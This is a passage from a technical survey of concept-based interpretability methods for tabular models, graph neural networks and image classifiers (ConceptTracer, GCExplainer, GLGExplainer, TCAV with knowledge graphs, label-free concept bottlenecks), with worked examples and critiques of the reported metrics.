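Each rule is easy to read but describes its entry only in part. The third rule covers 236 rows, but 742 others activate the entry strongly for reasons the rule doesn't include. The model also uses the exact amount of each entry to make its prediction, while a rule gives only a yes or no. The program finds no rule for some entries that the model still uses.

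Rules have only 2.4 conditions on average, but a full explanation can be long. A typical prediction has about 29 active entries for Adult and 115 for Covertype, compared with three for Spambase. Some entries are nearly the same, like the first two in the table, and Elhadri and colleagues suggest removing redundant rules in future work. They did not test whether people understand the explanations.

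### Neurons in a pre-trained table model

Instead of training an SAE, an analyst can check whether single neurons respond to known concepts. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) does this for TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. The tool is post-hoc, but it takes its concepts from standard diagnosis codes, which range from "diseases of the circulatory system" to specific conditions, rather than extracting them without labels.

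ConceptTracer calculates two numbers for neuron $i$ and concept $j$. Saliency is the normalised mutual information $\hat I(a_i, b_j)$, which measures how much the neuron's activations $a_i$ and the concept labels $b_j$ reveal about each other. Selectivity is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency:

$$\mathrm{selectivity}(a_i, b_j) = \frac{\hat I(a_i, b_j)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \hat I(a_i, b_c)} .$$

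If a neuron has saliencies of 0.12 for heart failure and 0.04 for each of two other diagnoses, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6. Adding two more diagnoses, each with a saliency of 0.04, lowers it to 0.12 / 0.28 = 0.43, although the neuron hasn't changed. Selectivity values are therefore comparable only when they are computed over the same list of concepts.

Knauer and colleagues applied the tool to emergency-department records with 64 columns. TabPFN predicted outcomes such as admission and death in hospital, with AUC values between 0.79 and 0.85. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. They then shuffled the diagnosis labels many times to see which associations could be due to chance. Of the 4,608 neurons (192 in each of 24 layers), fewer than 1% (about 46) were significantly salient and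 selective for any concept.

One neuron responded more to some fluid and electrolyte disorders than to others, even though the input table groups them in one column. Another responded to circulatory disease in general, which the table spreads over several columns. So TabPFN seems to contain concepts both narrower and broader than its columns. These are only associations, because Knauer and colleagues did not change the neurons to see whether the predictions depend on them. The low percentage doesn't mean that TabPFN ignores most diagnoses, because a concept can be a direction that involves many neurons.

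### Concepts as small sets of value ranges

Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that a concept in a table should be a small set of columns with limits on their values. In their examples, "financial instability" is an income between $15,000 and $25,000 and a debt above $5,000, while a "luxury property" is at least 250 square metres, at most 2 kilometres from the centre and built in 2020 or later. They call such a set a prototypical part, by analogy with image models that recognise a bird from typical parts such as its beak.

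They expect people to understand one such unit more easily than dozens of separate column weights. They also expect it to expose bad reasoning, such as predicting financial risk from a range of applicant numbers combined with a time after noon.

Karolczak and Stefanowski's position paper proposes no new method. They base their claim of easier understanding on psychological theory and studies of other kinds of explanation, and acknowledge that the benefits remain largely unproven in demanding real settings. XNNTab's rules already have the form they recommend, but only describe the hidden features after training. They want models to learn these sets during training and reason with them directly.

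### Correlated columns and proxies

When two columns almost always agree, the data can't show which one a model should use. Suppose columns A and B are both 1 or both 0 in every real row. A model that computes 2A and one that computes A + B make the same predictions on these rows, but a column-by-column explanation gives A a weight of 2 in the first model and 1 in the second. An advantage of groups like TabCBM's is that treating the pair as one concept gives the same contribution in both models, which is 2 when both columns are 1. The models differ only on rows where A and B disagree, and an explainer that switches columns off one at a time creates such rows.

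A model can also discriminate through correlated attributes, without a column for the protected trait. Suppose 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men work part-time, and a model rejects all part-time workers. It rejects 80% of the women and 20% of the men, even if the table doesn't record gender. "Part-time" is a clear concept that explains every decision, so neither a completeness score nor a fidelity score would reveal the disparity.

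An analyst who has the genders in a separate file can still use them to sort rows and train a CAV. A strong score would show that the model is sensitive to a direction that separates women from men, but not which columns carry that information. Pendyala and Choi leave the search for proxies to future work. XNNTab's rules name columns, but they don't show whether a column is a proxy for another attribute. Elhadri and colleagues print 15 entries for the Adult dataset, and the rules for the six most widely active ones all include "not married", which may stand in for age or sex.

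*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that the choice of concepts reflects cultural and social assumptions, which can disadvantage some groups. It also warns that protected traits can leak through the concepts of a bottleneck model. In tabular data, a learned "financial stability" score could therefore contain information about gender that its name doesn't suggest.

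### No agreed ground truth

People can see whether a group of image segments shows tyres, but not whether a combination of income, age and working hours is a real pattern. Karolczak and Stefanowski note that there are no tables with agreed concepts to compare a method's output against. They propose synthetic tables with built-in concepts, as a counterpart to the annotated bird photographs. Pendyala and Choi's XOR data are a simple case, since the two columns that determine the class are known.

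Such a benchmark would need to define what counts as recovering a concept. Suppose its designers build in "debt ratio above 0.3", and a method returns "debt above 10,000 and income below 40,000". Both descriptions include the first loan applicant and exclude the second. But someone who owes 40,000 and earns 100,000 has a ratio of 0.4 and meets only the built-in concept, while someone who owes 11,000 and earns 39,000 has a ratio of 0.28 and meets only the returned one. Karolczak and Stefanowski would define the built-in concepts as value ranges. This would exclude ratios and favour methods that return ranges.

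The concepts built into a benchmark determine its labels, but a trained model may not use them to predict those labels. If another column correlates closely with the debt ratio, a model can be accurate by using that column instead. A post-hoc method that reported the debt ratio would then match the benchmark but describe the model incorrectly.

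## Nodes and their neighbourhoods in graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the users and replies in a discussion thread. Most models for tabular data treat each row separately, but a node's role depends on its neighbours. For example, a carbon atom can belong to a ring or a chain. A candidate concept in a graph is therefore a node together with its neighbourhood.

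In each layer of a graph neural network (GNN), a node combines its neighbours' activations with its own, so after three layers its activation can depend on nodes up to three edges away. For example, a "house" has five nodes. The top node has edges to two middle nodes, which also have an edge between them. Each middle node has an edge to the bottom node below it, and the two bottom nodes share an edge. Suppose every node starts with the value 1, and each round replaces a node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. After one round, the top and bottom nodes have the value 2 and the middle nodes have 3. After another round, the top node has 3 + 3 = 6, each middle node has 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, and each bottom node has 3 + 2 = 5. Any other house gives the same three values, so nodes with the same structural role get the same value even if they are far apart. In a real network, learned weights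 and stray edges make the activations similar but not identical.

### GCExplainer

Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *GCExplainer*, use this property to adapt ACE to graphs. Their method is post-hoc and has four steps:

1. Run the trained GNN and record every node's activation in the last layer that combines neighbours.
2. Divide the activations into $k$ clusters with k-means. Each cluster is a concept.
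3. For each cluster, take the five nodes nearest to its centre and draw each one with its $n$-hop neighbourhood, which contains all nodes at most $n$ edges away.
4. Look at the five drawings and decide what they have in common.

The method doesn't need to segment the input, since a graph already consists of nodes. It also avoids ACE's grey filler, because the GNN processes the whole graph as usual.

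Magister and colleagues also tried two other clustering algorithms, which tended to group neighbouring nodes from the same house. Such a cluster describes one place in the graph instead of a recurring pattern. Of eight detailed house concepts on a checklist, k-means recovered up to five from the raw activations, and the other algorithms recovered none. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the algorithms produced different numbers of clusters.

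### Completeness from a decision tree

One of the test datasets, BA-Shapes, is a single graph of 700 nodes. It consists of a random base graph of 300 nodes and 80 attached houses, which make up the other 400. The GNN has to classify each node as base, top, middle or bottom.

To measure completeness, Magister and colleagues train a decision tree to predict a node's true class from its cluster number alone. The tree's best prediction for each cluster is its most common class. Suppose the top and middle nodes share a cluster, while the base and bottom nodes each have their own. The shared cluster contains 80 top nodes and 160 middle nodes, so the tree predicts "middle" and misclassifies the 80 top nodes. It classifies 620 of the 700 nodes correctly, so completeness is 0.886.

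Unlike the original completeness score, this version does not correct for guessing or for the model's own accuracy. One cluster containing every node would score 300/700 = 0.43, because the tree would always predict "base". The score can also exceed the model's accuracy, as it did on BA-Shapes (0.964 against 0.956).

Most importantly, the decision tree bypasses the GNN's output layer, whereas the original score keeps the model's remaining layers. Randomizing the output layer's weights would change the GNN's predictions but not the clusters or their completeness. The score therefore measures how well the clusters predict the true classes, which is only indirect evidence of how the GNN makes its predictions.

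### Purity and the choice of $k$ and $n$

Magister and colleagues call a concept pure if its drawings all show the same graph. They measure this with the graph edit distance, the lowest total cost of the edits that turn one graph into another:

$$\mathrm{GED}(g_1, g_2) = \min_{(e_1, \dots, e_r) \in \gamma(g_1, g_2)} \sum_{i=1}^{r} c(e_i).$$

Here $\gamma(g_1, g_2)$ contains every sequence of edits that turns $g_1$ into $g_2$, and $c(e_i)$ is the cost of edit $e_i$. In this example, adding or removing a node or an edge has a cost of 1. If the drawing nearest to the centre is a plain house, a house with one extra edge is at distance 1, and a house with an extra node and the edge that attaches it is at distance 2. The average distance from the nearest drawing is then 1.5. Despite the name, a lower purity score is better, and 0 is perfect.

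Edit distances take a long time to compute, so the score uses only the three drawings nearest to the centre and skips graphs with more than 15 nodes. A cluster can therefore get a perfect score even if its outer members look quite different.

The analyst chooses $k$ and $n$. These are the results for BA-Shapes:

| $k$ | Completeness | Average purity, $n$ = 1 | Average purity, $n$ = 2 | Average purity, $n$ = 3 |
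|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.810 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

Completeness depends only on $k$, because $n$ affects the drawings and not the clusters. With five clusters, different kinds of node are grouped together. Two hops are enough to show the whole house from any of its nodes, but three hops add many base nodes that hide it. Magister and colleagues conclude that $k$ = 10 and $n$ = 2 work best.

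That conclusion partly reflects their judgement of the drawings, since three other settings have better purity scores. The perfect score at $k$ = 15 and $n$ = 3 may result from the size limit, which excludes many of the large, untidy neighbourhoods. The best drawing for a reader may also leave out nodes that influence the activation. The GNN for BA-Shapes has three layers that combine information from neighbours, so it can use nodes one hop beyond a two-hop drawing.

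### Results on seven datasets

BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs, and the other three synthetic datasets attach grids or cycles to a base graph or a tree. The two real datasets contain many separate graphs, each with its own label. The GNN classifies molecules in Mutagenicity as mutagenic or not, and discussion threads in Reddit-Binary by type of interaction.

| Dataset | Completeness | GNN accuracy | Average purity |
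|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | 3.375 |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 0.990 or 0.952 | 4.923 |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 or 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 0.955 | 1.167 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 0.957 | 3.100 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 | 6.968 |
| Reddit-Binary | 0.967 | 0.899 | 5.400 |

Magister and colleagues swap the accuracies for BA-Community and BA-Grid in one of their tables, so they give two different accuracies for each dataset. They also state an average completeness of 0.753, but the seven scores in the table average 0.891.

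On the synthetic graphs, the drawings usually contained the expected shape and often more detail. In BA-Shapes, house nodes on the near and far sides of the edge to the base graph fell into separate clusters. For a node at the top of a house, GNNExplainer, an older method that looks for the part of a graph that matters to one prediction, highlighted the middle nodes and part of the base graph but not the whole house. Magister and colleagues find their drawings easier to understand, though they did not test this with other people.

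BA-Community had the lowest completeness. The base graphs took up many of the clusters, and one cluster mixed top and bottom nodes.

The results for molecules and threads are harder to judge because nobody knows the true motifs. Chemists associate mutagenicity with rings and the nitro group, NO₂. Rings appeared in clusters from both classes, and only one of the displayed molecule fragments contained NO₂. If guessing is right half the time, clusters with a completeness of 0.713 recovered 0.213 of the GNN's 0.369 advantage over guessing, or 58%. Magister and colleagues take this as a sign that they needed more than 30 clusters.

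For Reddit, the drawings showed star shapes, which Magister and colleagues interpret as an expert answering many questions or many users reacting to one topic. Two of these concepts looked so alike that the researchers needed the class labels to tell them apart. Purity, for which lower is better, was best with one-hop drawings, at 2.056 for $k$ = 20 compared with 9.000 for two hops. The researchers still preferred two hops because the one-hop drawings were too simple to interpret.

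### From nodes to whole graphs

A molecule has one label, but GCExplainer assigns a concept to each atom. To explain the label, Magister and colleagues count how many atoms belong to each concept and display the most common concepts. One molecule had 53 atoms and contained 6 of the 30 concepts. The most common concept, which covered 33 atoms, showed a row of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached.

This count shows how common each concept is, not how much it affects the prediction. A nitro group has only three atoms, so even if it determined the prediction, it would rank far below ordinary carbon and hydrogen. ACE would compute a TCAV score at this stage, but GCExplainer has no comparable test.

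*Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the counts to another classifier, after dividing each count by the largest. If a graph has 6 nodes with concept A, 3 with B and 1 with C, its vector is (1, 0.5, 0.17). A Logic Explained Network, which expresses its decisions as logical formulas, predicts the class from this vector.

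Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues applied the method to microscope images of breast tissue. A segmentation network located the cell nuclei, and each nucleus became a node with edges to its nearest neighbours. They trained a GNN on 310 images, and it distinguished cancer from healthy or benign tissue with 89.7% accuracy on 78 others. For one image of invasive cancer, the formula used only two of the 19 concepts present. They interpret one as dividing cells and the other as nuclei with a complex internal structure. They leave it to future work to have medical experts name the concepts.

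More clusters did not always improve completeness. At one setting, it rose from 71% with 4 clusters to 82% with 256, then fell to 73% with 512. With 512 clusters, there were more concepts than training images, so overfitting is a likely cause of the drop.

The formulas can also miss rare concepts. They count a concept as present only if its value is above 0.5, so in the example above, B and C would count as absent. A few dividing cells among hundreds of ordinary ones would also count as absent, even if they mattered for the diagnosis. Like any method based on counts, this method ignores how the concepts are arranged in the graph.

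### Testing an interpretation with GCI

Someone who looks at five drawings and sees a ring may be wrong about the rest of the cluster. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2023), in *GCI*, therefore write each interpretation as a function $h$ that returns true or false for a graph. The alignment between $h$ and a concept with the set of graphs $G$ is

$$q(G, h) = \frac{|\{g \in G : h(g)\ \text{is true}\}|}{|G|}.$$

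If 30 of a concept's 40 graphs contain a ring, the interpretation "contains a ring" has an alignment of 0.75 with that concept. An expert writes the test for a ring once and a program applies it to every graph, so nobody has to label the graphs by hand. Computing the alignment of each interpretation with each concept gives a table that shows which interpretation fits which concept.

An interpretation can fit a concept well only because it is too broad, as can the name of a direction in a language model. "Contains carbon" would fit almost every concept, so the analyst also needs to test the interpretation on graphs outside the concept.

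Kazhdan and colleagues first tested GCI on 1,000 graphs with blue, red or yellow nodes. GCExplainer's three clusters matched the colours almost perfectly. Alignment fell clearly when the researchers randomly moved 20% of the graphs to other clusters.

In another test, the class depended only on whether a graph was blue or red. Some graphs of both classes also contained a purple node or a square. The GNN did not need these features, but GCExplainer still found clusters for them, with alignments above 0.7. Like the asphalt under police vans, these clusters are recognisable but irrelevant to the prediction.

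They then studied a GNN that predicts whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. To interpret its concepts, they used tests for six chemical groups and an aromatic ring. Hydroxyl, ketone and the aromatic ring aligned strongly with concepts in both classes, so their presence alone does not explain what separates the classes.

A classifier that used only the seven test results reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the GNN. Guessing gives 0.5, so the classifier achieved only about two-thirds of the GNN's improvement over guessing (0.26 of 0.38), though Kazhdan and colleagues consider the two scores close. The classifier also learned from the true labels, so its score does not show that the GNN relies on the same chemical groups.

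### Logical rules built from subgraphs

A prediction may depend on a combination of concepts, such as a house together with a grid. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduces GLGExplainer, a post-hoc method that searches for such combinations. An existing explainer first marks the important edges in each graph, and the connected pieces formed by those edges become the candidate units.

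A second GNN turns each piece into a vector $e$, and training places a set of prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$ among these vectors. Each prototype is a concept. The weight of a piece for prototype $i$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\|e - p_i\|^2 + 1}{\|e - p_i\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a piece has squared distances of 0.25 and 4 from two prototypes, the ratios are about 5 and 1.25, which give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. GLGExplainer then rounds these to 1 and 0, and counts a concept as present in a graph if at least one piece belongs to it. A Logic Explained Network learns to reproduce the original GNN's predictions from these concepts and outputs a formula for each class.

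Azzolin and colleagues tested GLGExplainer on graphs that could contain a house, a grid and a wheel. The correct class was 1 for graphs with exactly two of the shapes and 0 for all others. The GNN wrongly assigned every training graph with all three shapes to class 1, and so did the extracted formula. A formula that only described the true labels would have put these graphs in class 0, so this is good evidence that GLGExplainer can reveal a model's mistakes.

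On test data, its predictions matched the GNN's for 96% of these graphs, 81% of the molecules in Mutagenicity and 85% of the graphs of face-to-face contacts in a hospital. For the molecules, it used only two concepts, NO₂ and "others", and its formula for the mutagenic class reduced to the presence of NO₂. However, Azzolin and colleagues had set the cut-off for important edges for this dataset by comparing the results with known motifs, so the rediscovery of NO₂ relied partly on prior knowledge. They did not use such knowledge for the other datasets.

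#### Rules with no matching molecule

A rule is useful only if readers can see what its concepts refer to. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for measuring fidelity on abstract concepts instead of on the subgraphs that readers see. They report that one of these methods, GraphTrail (Armgaan and colleagues, 2024), has a fidelity of 66% on Mutagenicity, but that none of the subgraphs in its explanation is chemically valid or matches a molecule in the dataset. They are proposing a rival method, so this result needs independent confirmation.

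LogicXGNN defines a concept by the exact shape of a node's neighbourhood and a pattern in the node's activation. A decision tree selects the numbers in a graph's averaged activation that best separate the GNN's predicted classes, and sets a threshold for each. A node's pattern has a 1 for each of these numbers that is above the threshold in the node's own activation. For example, if a threshold is 0.18 and a graph's two nodes have values of 0.30 and 0.10, their average of 0.20 is above the threshold, but only the first node gets a 1. Another decision tree combines the concepts into rules for the classes, and further trees describe the concepts in terms of input features, such as the type of the central atom.

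Every concept corresponds to real neighbourhoods in the training data. In one small example, the whole explanation is that a graph belongs to class 1 if it has a node with exactly two edges. But adding an edge to a neighbourhood changes its shape and so creates a different concept, whereas GCExplainer could still put a node with the extra edge and a node without it in one cluster.

Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN improves fidelity by more than 20% on average, measured on the final subgraphs. They introduced this measure themselves and designed the method to do well on it, but it does test the explanation that a reader receives. Another recent method, *GnnXemplar* (2025), expresses its rules in natural language.

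### Graph concepts learned during training

*Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Concept Encoder Module, a self-explaining successor to GCExplainer. The module converts each node's activation into a code of 0s and 1s, and nodes with the same code share a concept. A 10-digit code allows up to 1,024 concepts, so the analyst sets only an upper limit on the number of concepts. For a whole graph, the module averages the nodes' values before rounding and passes the result to a Logic Explained Network.

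Across five training runs per dataset, the module's accuracy was similar to or better than that of ordinary GNNs. Its concepts were up to about 12% more complete than GCExplainer's, though not on Reddit-Binary. It also found rare patterns, such as a house attached to the base graph by its top node. Some of these concepts contained only one node, which makes it hard to tell a rare pattern from an accident. Like GCExplainer, the module gives each node only one concept, and its drawings can include irrelevant neighbours.

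*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026) presents a newer self-explaining design that selects concepts by how much they reduce uncertainty about the class, then predicts from them with weighted rules. The paper argues that Boolean formulas do not show how much each concept contributes, and that post-hoc formulas only approximate the GNN. On Mutagenicity, GLGExplainer's predictions differed from the GNN's for about one molecule in five, which supports the second objection.

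## Concept vocabularies borrowed from outside the dataset

The names that Kazhdan and colleagues tested on clusters of molecules came from chemistry, not from their dataset. Analysts in other fields can borrow names from a knowledge graph, a hierarchy of classes or a language model. They still need a way to connect each name to the network's activations, such as a set of examples that other people have tagged or a second model that scores how well a name fits an input.

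### Examples retrieved from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores things as nodes and the relations between them, such as "is a kind of", as edges. *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) uses two of these graphs, WordNet and Wikidata, to find the examples that TCAV requires. WordNet links more than 100,000 word meanings. Wikidata has more than 100 million items, with links to Wikipedia and to the image archive Wikimedia Commons.

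The analyst types a word such as "house" and picks the intended Wikidata entry, since the word also matches a television drama, a style of dance music and a chamber of the US Congress. A program then collects images that Wikimedia Commons links to the entry or its subclasses. For text, it takes sentences from the matching Wikipedia articles. It draws counter-examples from unrelated entries. If the examples look wrong, the analyst can move up the Wikidata graph to "building" or down to "cottage". The analyst then trains a CAV on the examples and counter-examples, as in TCAV.

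Volunteers' tags can serve as concept labels, but some concepts have far more examples than others. Wikimedia Commons had 31,158 images for "cat", compared with 1,080 in Pascal VOC, a hand-labelled collection. Wikipedia had only 55 sentences for "tow truck". Some concept activation vectors (CAVs) trained on 30 or 50 examples were inaccurate and varied from layer to layer, but they improved with more than 200.

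Tětková and colleagues tested the stability of the CAVs on two image models and two text models. They redrew the counter-examples ten times and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting CAVs, which is 1 for identical directions. The averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.86. They then trained CAVs for five concepts on Pascal VOC photographs, and the similarity between these and the Wikimedia CAVs was only 0.15 to 0.5. Yet in later layers, the Wikimedia CAVs classified Pascal VOC photographs with 65% to 97% accuracy, so two CAVs can detect the same concept even when their directions are quite different.

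This matters because a TCAV score depends on the direction of the CAV. Suppose one source gives the CAV (1, 0) and the other gives (0.28, 0.96), with a cosine similarity of 0.28. If the gradient of the class score is (−0.3, 0.4), the sensitivity is −0.3 with the first CAV and 0.28 × (−0.3) + 0.96 × 0.4 = 0.3 with the second, so the same concept counts against the class in one explanation and for it in the other. Tětková and colleagues did not compute TCAV scores, so it is unclear how often this happens. An analyst can check by collecting examples from two sources and comparing the scores.

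Their results suggest that networks arrange concepts somewhat as WordNet does. When two of three narrow concepts were fruits, the two fruits had the most similar CAVs about 90% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The figure was also about 90% for motor vehicles, but only about 60% for sports, a much broader category.

### Searching a class hierarchy for a neuron's name

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction, starting from one neuron's activity and searching for a name for it, a procedure called concept induction. Their network sorts photographs into ten scenes, such as kitchen and highway. They examined a late layer of 64 neurons, 50 of which responded to at least one image.

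For each neuron, a set $P$ contains the images that activate it to at least 80% of its highest value, and a set $N$ contains those that reach at most 20%. A program called ECII then searches about two million classes derived from Wikipedia for the class, or combination of classes, that best separates $P$ from $N$. It ranks each candidate $E$ by

$$\mathrm{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : E \text{ applies to } p\}| + |\{n \in N : E \text{ does not apply to } n\}|}{|P \cup N|} .$$

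ECII needs a list of the objects in an image to decide whether a class applies to it. Dalal and colleagues used the object tags of ADE20K, the dataset their photographs came from. They hadn't used these tags to train the network, but they acknowledge that the method depends on them. Concept induction therefore requires images that are already annotated or that another model has tagged.

Suppose 9 of 10 images in $P$ show a crosswalk, and so do 3 of 90 images in $N$. The coverage of "crosswalk" is (9 + 87) / 100 = 0.96. But a class that applies to none of the 100 images would still reach 0.90, because it is correctly absent from all of $N$. So high coverage is weak evidence when $N$ is much larger than $P$. In the study, the best candidate for every neuron had a coverage of at least 0.96. One of these candidates was "paper towels, jar", but none of the new images for that label activated its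 neuron.

Dalal and colleagues tested each name on new images they found by searching Google for that name. They considered a name confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron. For the neuron that ECII had named "crosswalk", 165 of 186 images (89%) activated it, compared with 29% of the images for other names. They confirmed ECII's names for 20 of the 50 neurons.

Dalal and colleagues repeated the test with names from two other sources. GPT-4 proposed names from the object tags, and they confirmed 27 of them, though many neurons shared a name such as "Street Scene". CLIP-Dissect uses an image-text model to choose names from 20,000 common English words, and they confirmed 8 of its names.

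A confirmed name can still be misleading, because the 80% rule ignores how often other images activate the neuron. The three sources gave neuron 18 very different names, and all three passed:

| Source | Name for neuron 18 | Images of that name that activate it | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECII | "slope" | 92% | 70% |
| CLIP-Dissect | "dining" | 93% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | "Outdoor Scenery" | 92% | 74% |

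The neuron responds to most images, so almost any name would do well. All three names also passed a statistical test, which checks only whether the neuron responds more strongly to images of the named concept than to other images.

Dalal and colleagues reduce such false alarms by requiring several neurons to respond at once. One of the four neurons named "skyscraper" responded to 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of other images. All four responded together to 81% of skyscraper images and 13% of others. Requiring a joint response makes the name more reliable, but the method does not measure how much any neuron contributes to a prediction.

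#### Descriptions by people, GPT-4 and ECII

A separate study compared how well people, GPT-4 and ECII describe photographs. For each of 45 pairs of image sets, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, each source listed seven concepts that distinguished one set from the other. The people writing descriptions saw the photographs, while GPT-4 and ECII received only the object tags. The analysis covered 265 participants, who repeatedly chose the more accurate of two descriptions.

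Participants preferred the human description to ECII's 83% of the time and to GPT-4's 69% of the time, and they preferred GPT-4's to ECII's 63% of the time. ECII tended to list objects, whereas GPT-4 could name the scene as a whole. But GPT-4 also proposed "Public Transport" for a set of beauty salons, possibly because the tags included "streetcar" and "tramcar". Participants saw no neurons, so their choices don't show which source explains a network best.

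### One model proposes names and another scores them

Image-text models such as CLIP remove the need for tagged examples. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images so that an image and a matching text receive similar vectors. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives the usual score for a concept name with vector $w_j$ and an image with vector $f$:

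$$s_j = \|f\| \cos(w_j, f).$$

An image with the vector (3, 4) scores 5 for "stripes", whose vector is (0.6, 0.8), and 3 for "spots", whose vector is (1, 0).

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) keeps the trained network frozen and fits a new linear classifier that predicts the class from such concept scores. The concept names come from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday relations. Alternatively, the analyst can use concept activation vectors (CAVs) learned from labelled examples.

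If the concepts miss too much of the information needed for prediction, a variant called PCBM-h adds a second predictor that works directly on the activations. Suppose the concepts give "zebra" a score of 1.2 and "horse" 1.5, and the second predictor adds 0.6 to "zebra". The model then predicts "zebra", although "horse" scores higher on the concepts alone. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this as keeping accuracy by sacrificing faithfulness to the bottleneck.

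*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to turn any network into a concept bottleneck model without concept labels. GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and a new layer learns to reproduce CLIP's scores for them from the network's activations. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) applies a related method to CLIP itself. Its concepts are sentences that GPT-3 wrote about each class. With one labelled image per class, the method was 11.7% more accurate than a linear classifier trained on the image vectors, probably because the sentences supply knowledge that a single image can't.

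#### Names based on the network's own directions

A language model that knows only the class names may propose the taste of a dish or the behaviour of a bird, which a photograph doesn't show. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, therefore start from extracted concepts. Their method, PCBM-ReD, has five steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in CLIP's image activations.
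2. A vision-language model describes the images that score highest on each direction, and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate names.
3. The language model rates each name from 1 to 10. It gives low ratings to names that are not visible, do not separate the classes or describe shortcuts such as the background.
4. An algorithm selects the names whose text vectors together best reconstruct the image activations.
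5. Each activation becomes a weighted sum of a few text vectors plus a remainder. The method discards the remainder and trains a linear classifier on the sum.

In the last step, the activation $I$ and the class scores $\hat y$ are

$$I = \sum_j w_j c_j + \epsilon, \qquad \hat y = W^{\top} \sum_j w_j c_j + b ,$$

where $c_j$ is the text vector of name $j$, $w_j$ its amount and $\epsilon$ the remainder. Each name therefore contributes $w_j W^{\top} c_j$ to the class scores. The method needs CLIP's text encoder, but an appendix to *Concepts from Representations* suggests using CAVs for other networks, with a language model deciding from captions which images contain a concept.

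#### A bottleneck without borrowed names

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, object that nobody knows in advance which concepts a network has learned. Their method, UCBM, finds concepts by applying NMF to the network's activations, then measures how similar each input is to each concept. It subtracts a learned threshold from each similarity and sets negative results to zero, so that only a few concepts reach the new linear classifier. On ImageNet, it used an average of 21 of its 3,000 concepts per photograph, while the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues used 4,238 of 4,521.

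Someone still has to name the concepts. In one example with seven concepts, Schrodi and colleagues named six, including "blue dotted ray skin", and marked the seventh with a question mark. UCBM is a useful comparison because it shows how accurate a bottleneck can be without a borrowed vocabulary.

### Explaining a model or replacing its last layers

A CAV or a neuron's name describes the original network, which still makes the predictions. The bottleneck methods keep that network's early layers but replace its final layers with a new classifier. Their explanations accurately describe how the new classifier combines its concept scores, but the original network may combine the same information differently.

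| Method | What it explains | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tětková and colleagues | Original network | None |
| Dalal and colleagues | Neurons of the original network | None |
| *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* | New classifier | −17.9 (birds) |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | New concept layer and classifier | −2.8 (ImageNet), −2.3 (birds), −3.0 (places) |
| Schrodi and colleagues | New classifier | −1.9 (ImageNet), −2.1 (birds), −2.8 (places) |
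| Gong and colleagues | New classifier on CLIP | −0.4 (average of 11 datasets) |

The figures for the first three bottleneck methods come from Schrodi and colleagues. The large loss on birds is for concepts from labelled attributes, so borrowed names did not cause it. The other two methods differ by less than a point, and they used different numbers of concepts, which also affects accuracy.

Gong and colleagues also report a small loss, but they measure it against a different baseline. PCBM-ReD reaches 86.97% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's frozen activations. Both classifiers are newly trained, so the result shows that the selected concept names preserve nearly all the information a linear classifier can use. It does not show how much accuracy a finished classifier would lose if it were converted.

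As with completeness scores, similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar predictions. On ImageNet, the original network classified 80.9% of the photographs correctly and UCBM 79.0%, so the two could disagree on anywhere from 2% to 40% of them. An analyst who wants to explain the original network should therefore measure how often the predictions match. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents a method designed to preserve the original classifier's predicted probabilities without using an image-text model.

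### Errors that the scoring model passes on

A concept layer that learns from CLIP also learns CLIP's mistakes. Suppose CLIP gives huskies a high score for "snow" even when they stand on grass, because the two often appear together in captions. A layer trained to match those scores will do the same, and its explanation for a photograph of a husky on a lawn will include snow. Comparing the layer's scores with CLIP's would not reveal the error, because they match. Finding it requires photographs that people have labelled, including huskies without snow and snow without huskies.

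*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions can hide this problem, as they can hide leakage. The "snow" score could help identify huskies because it responds to the dog.

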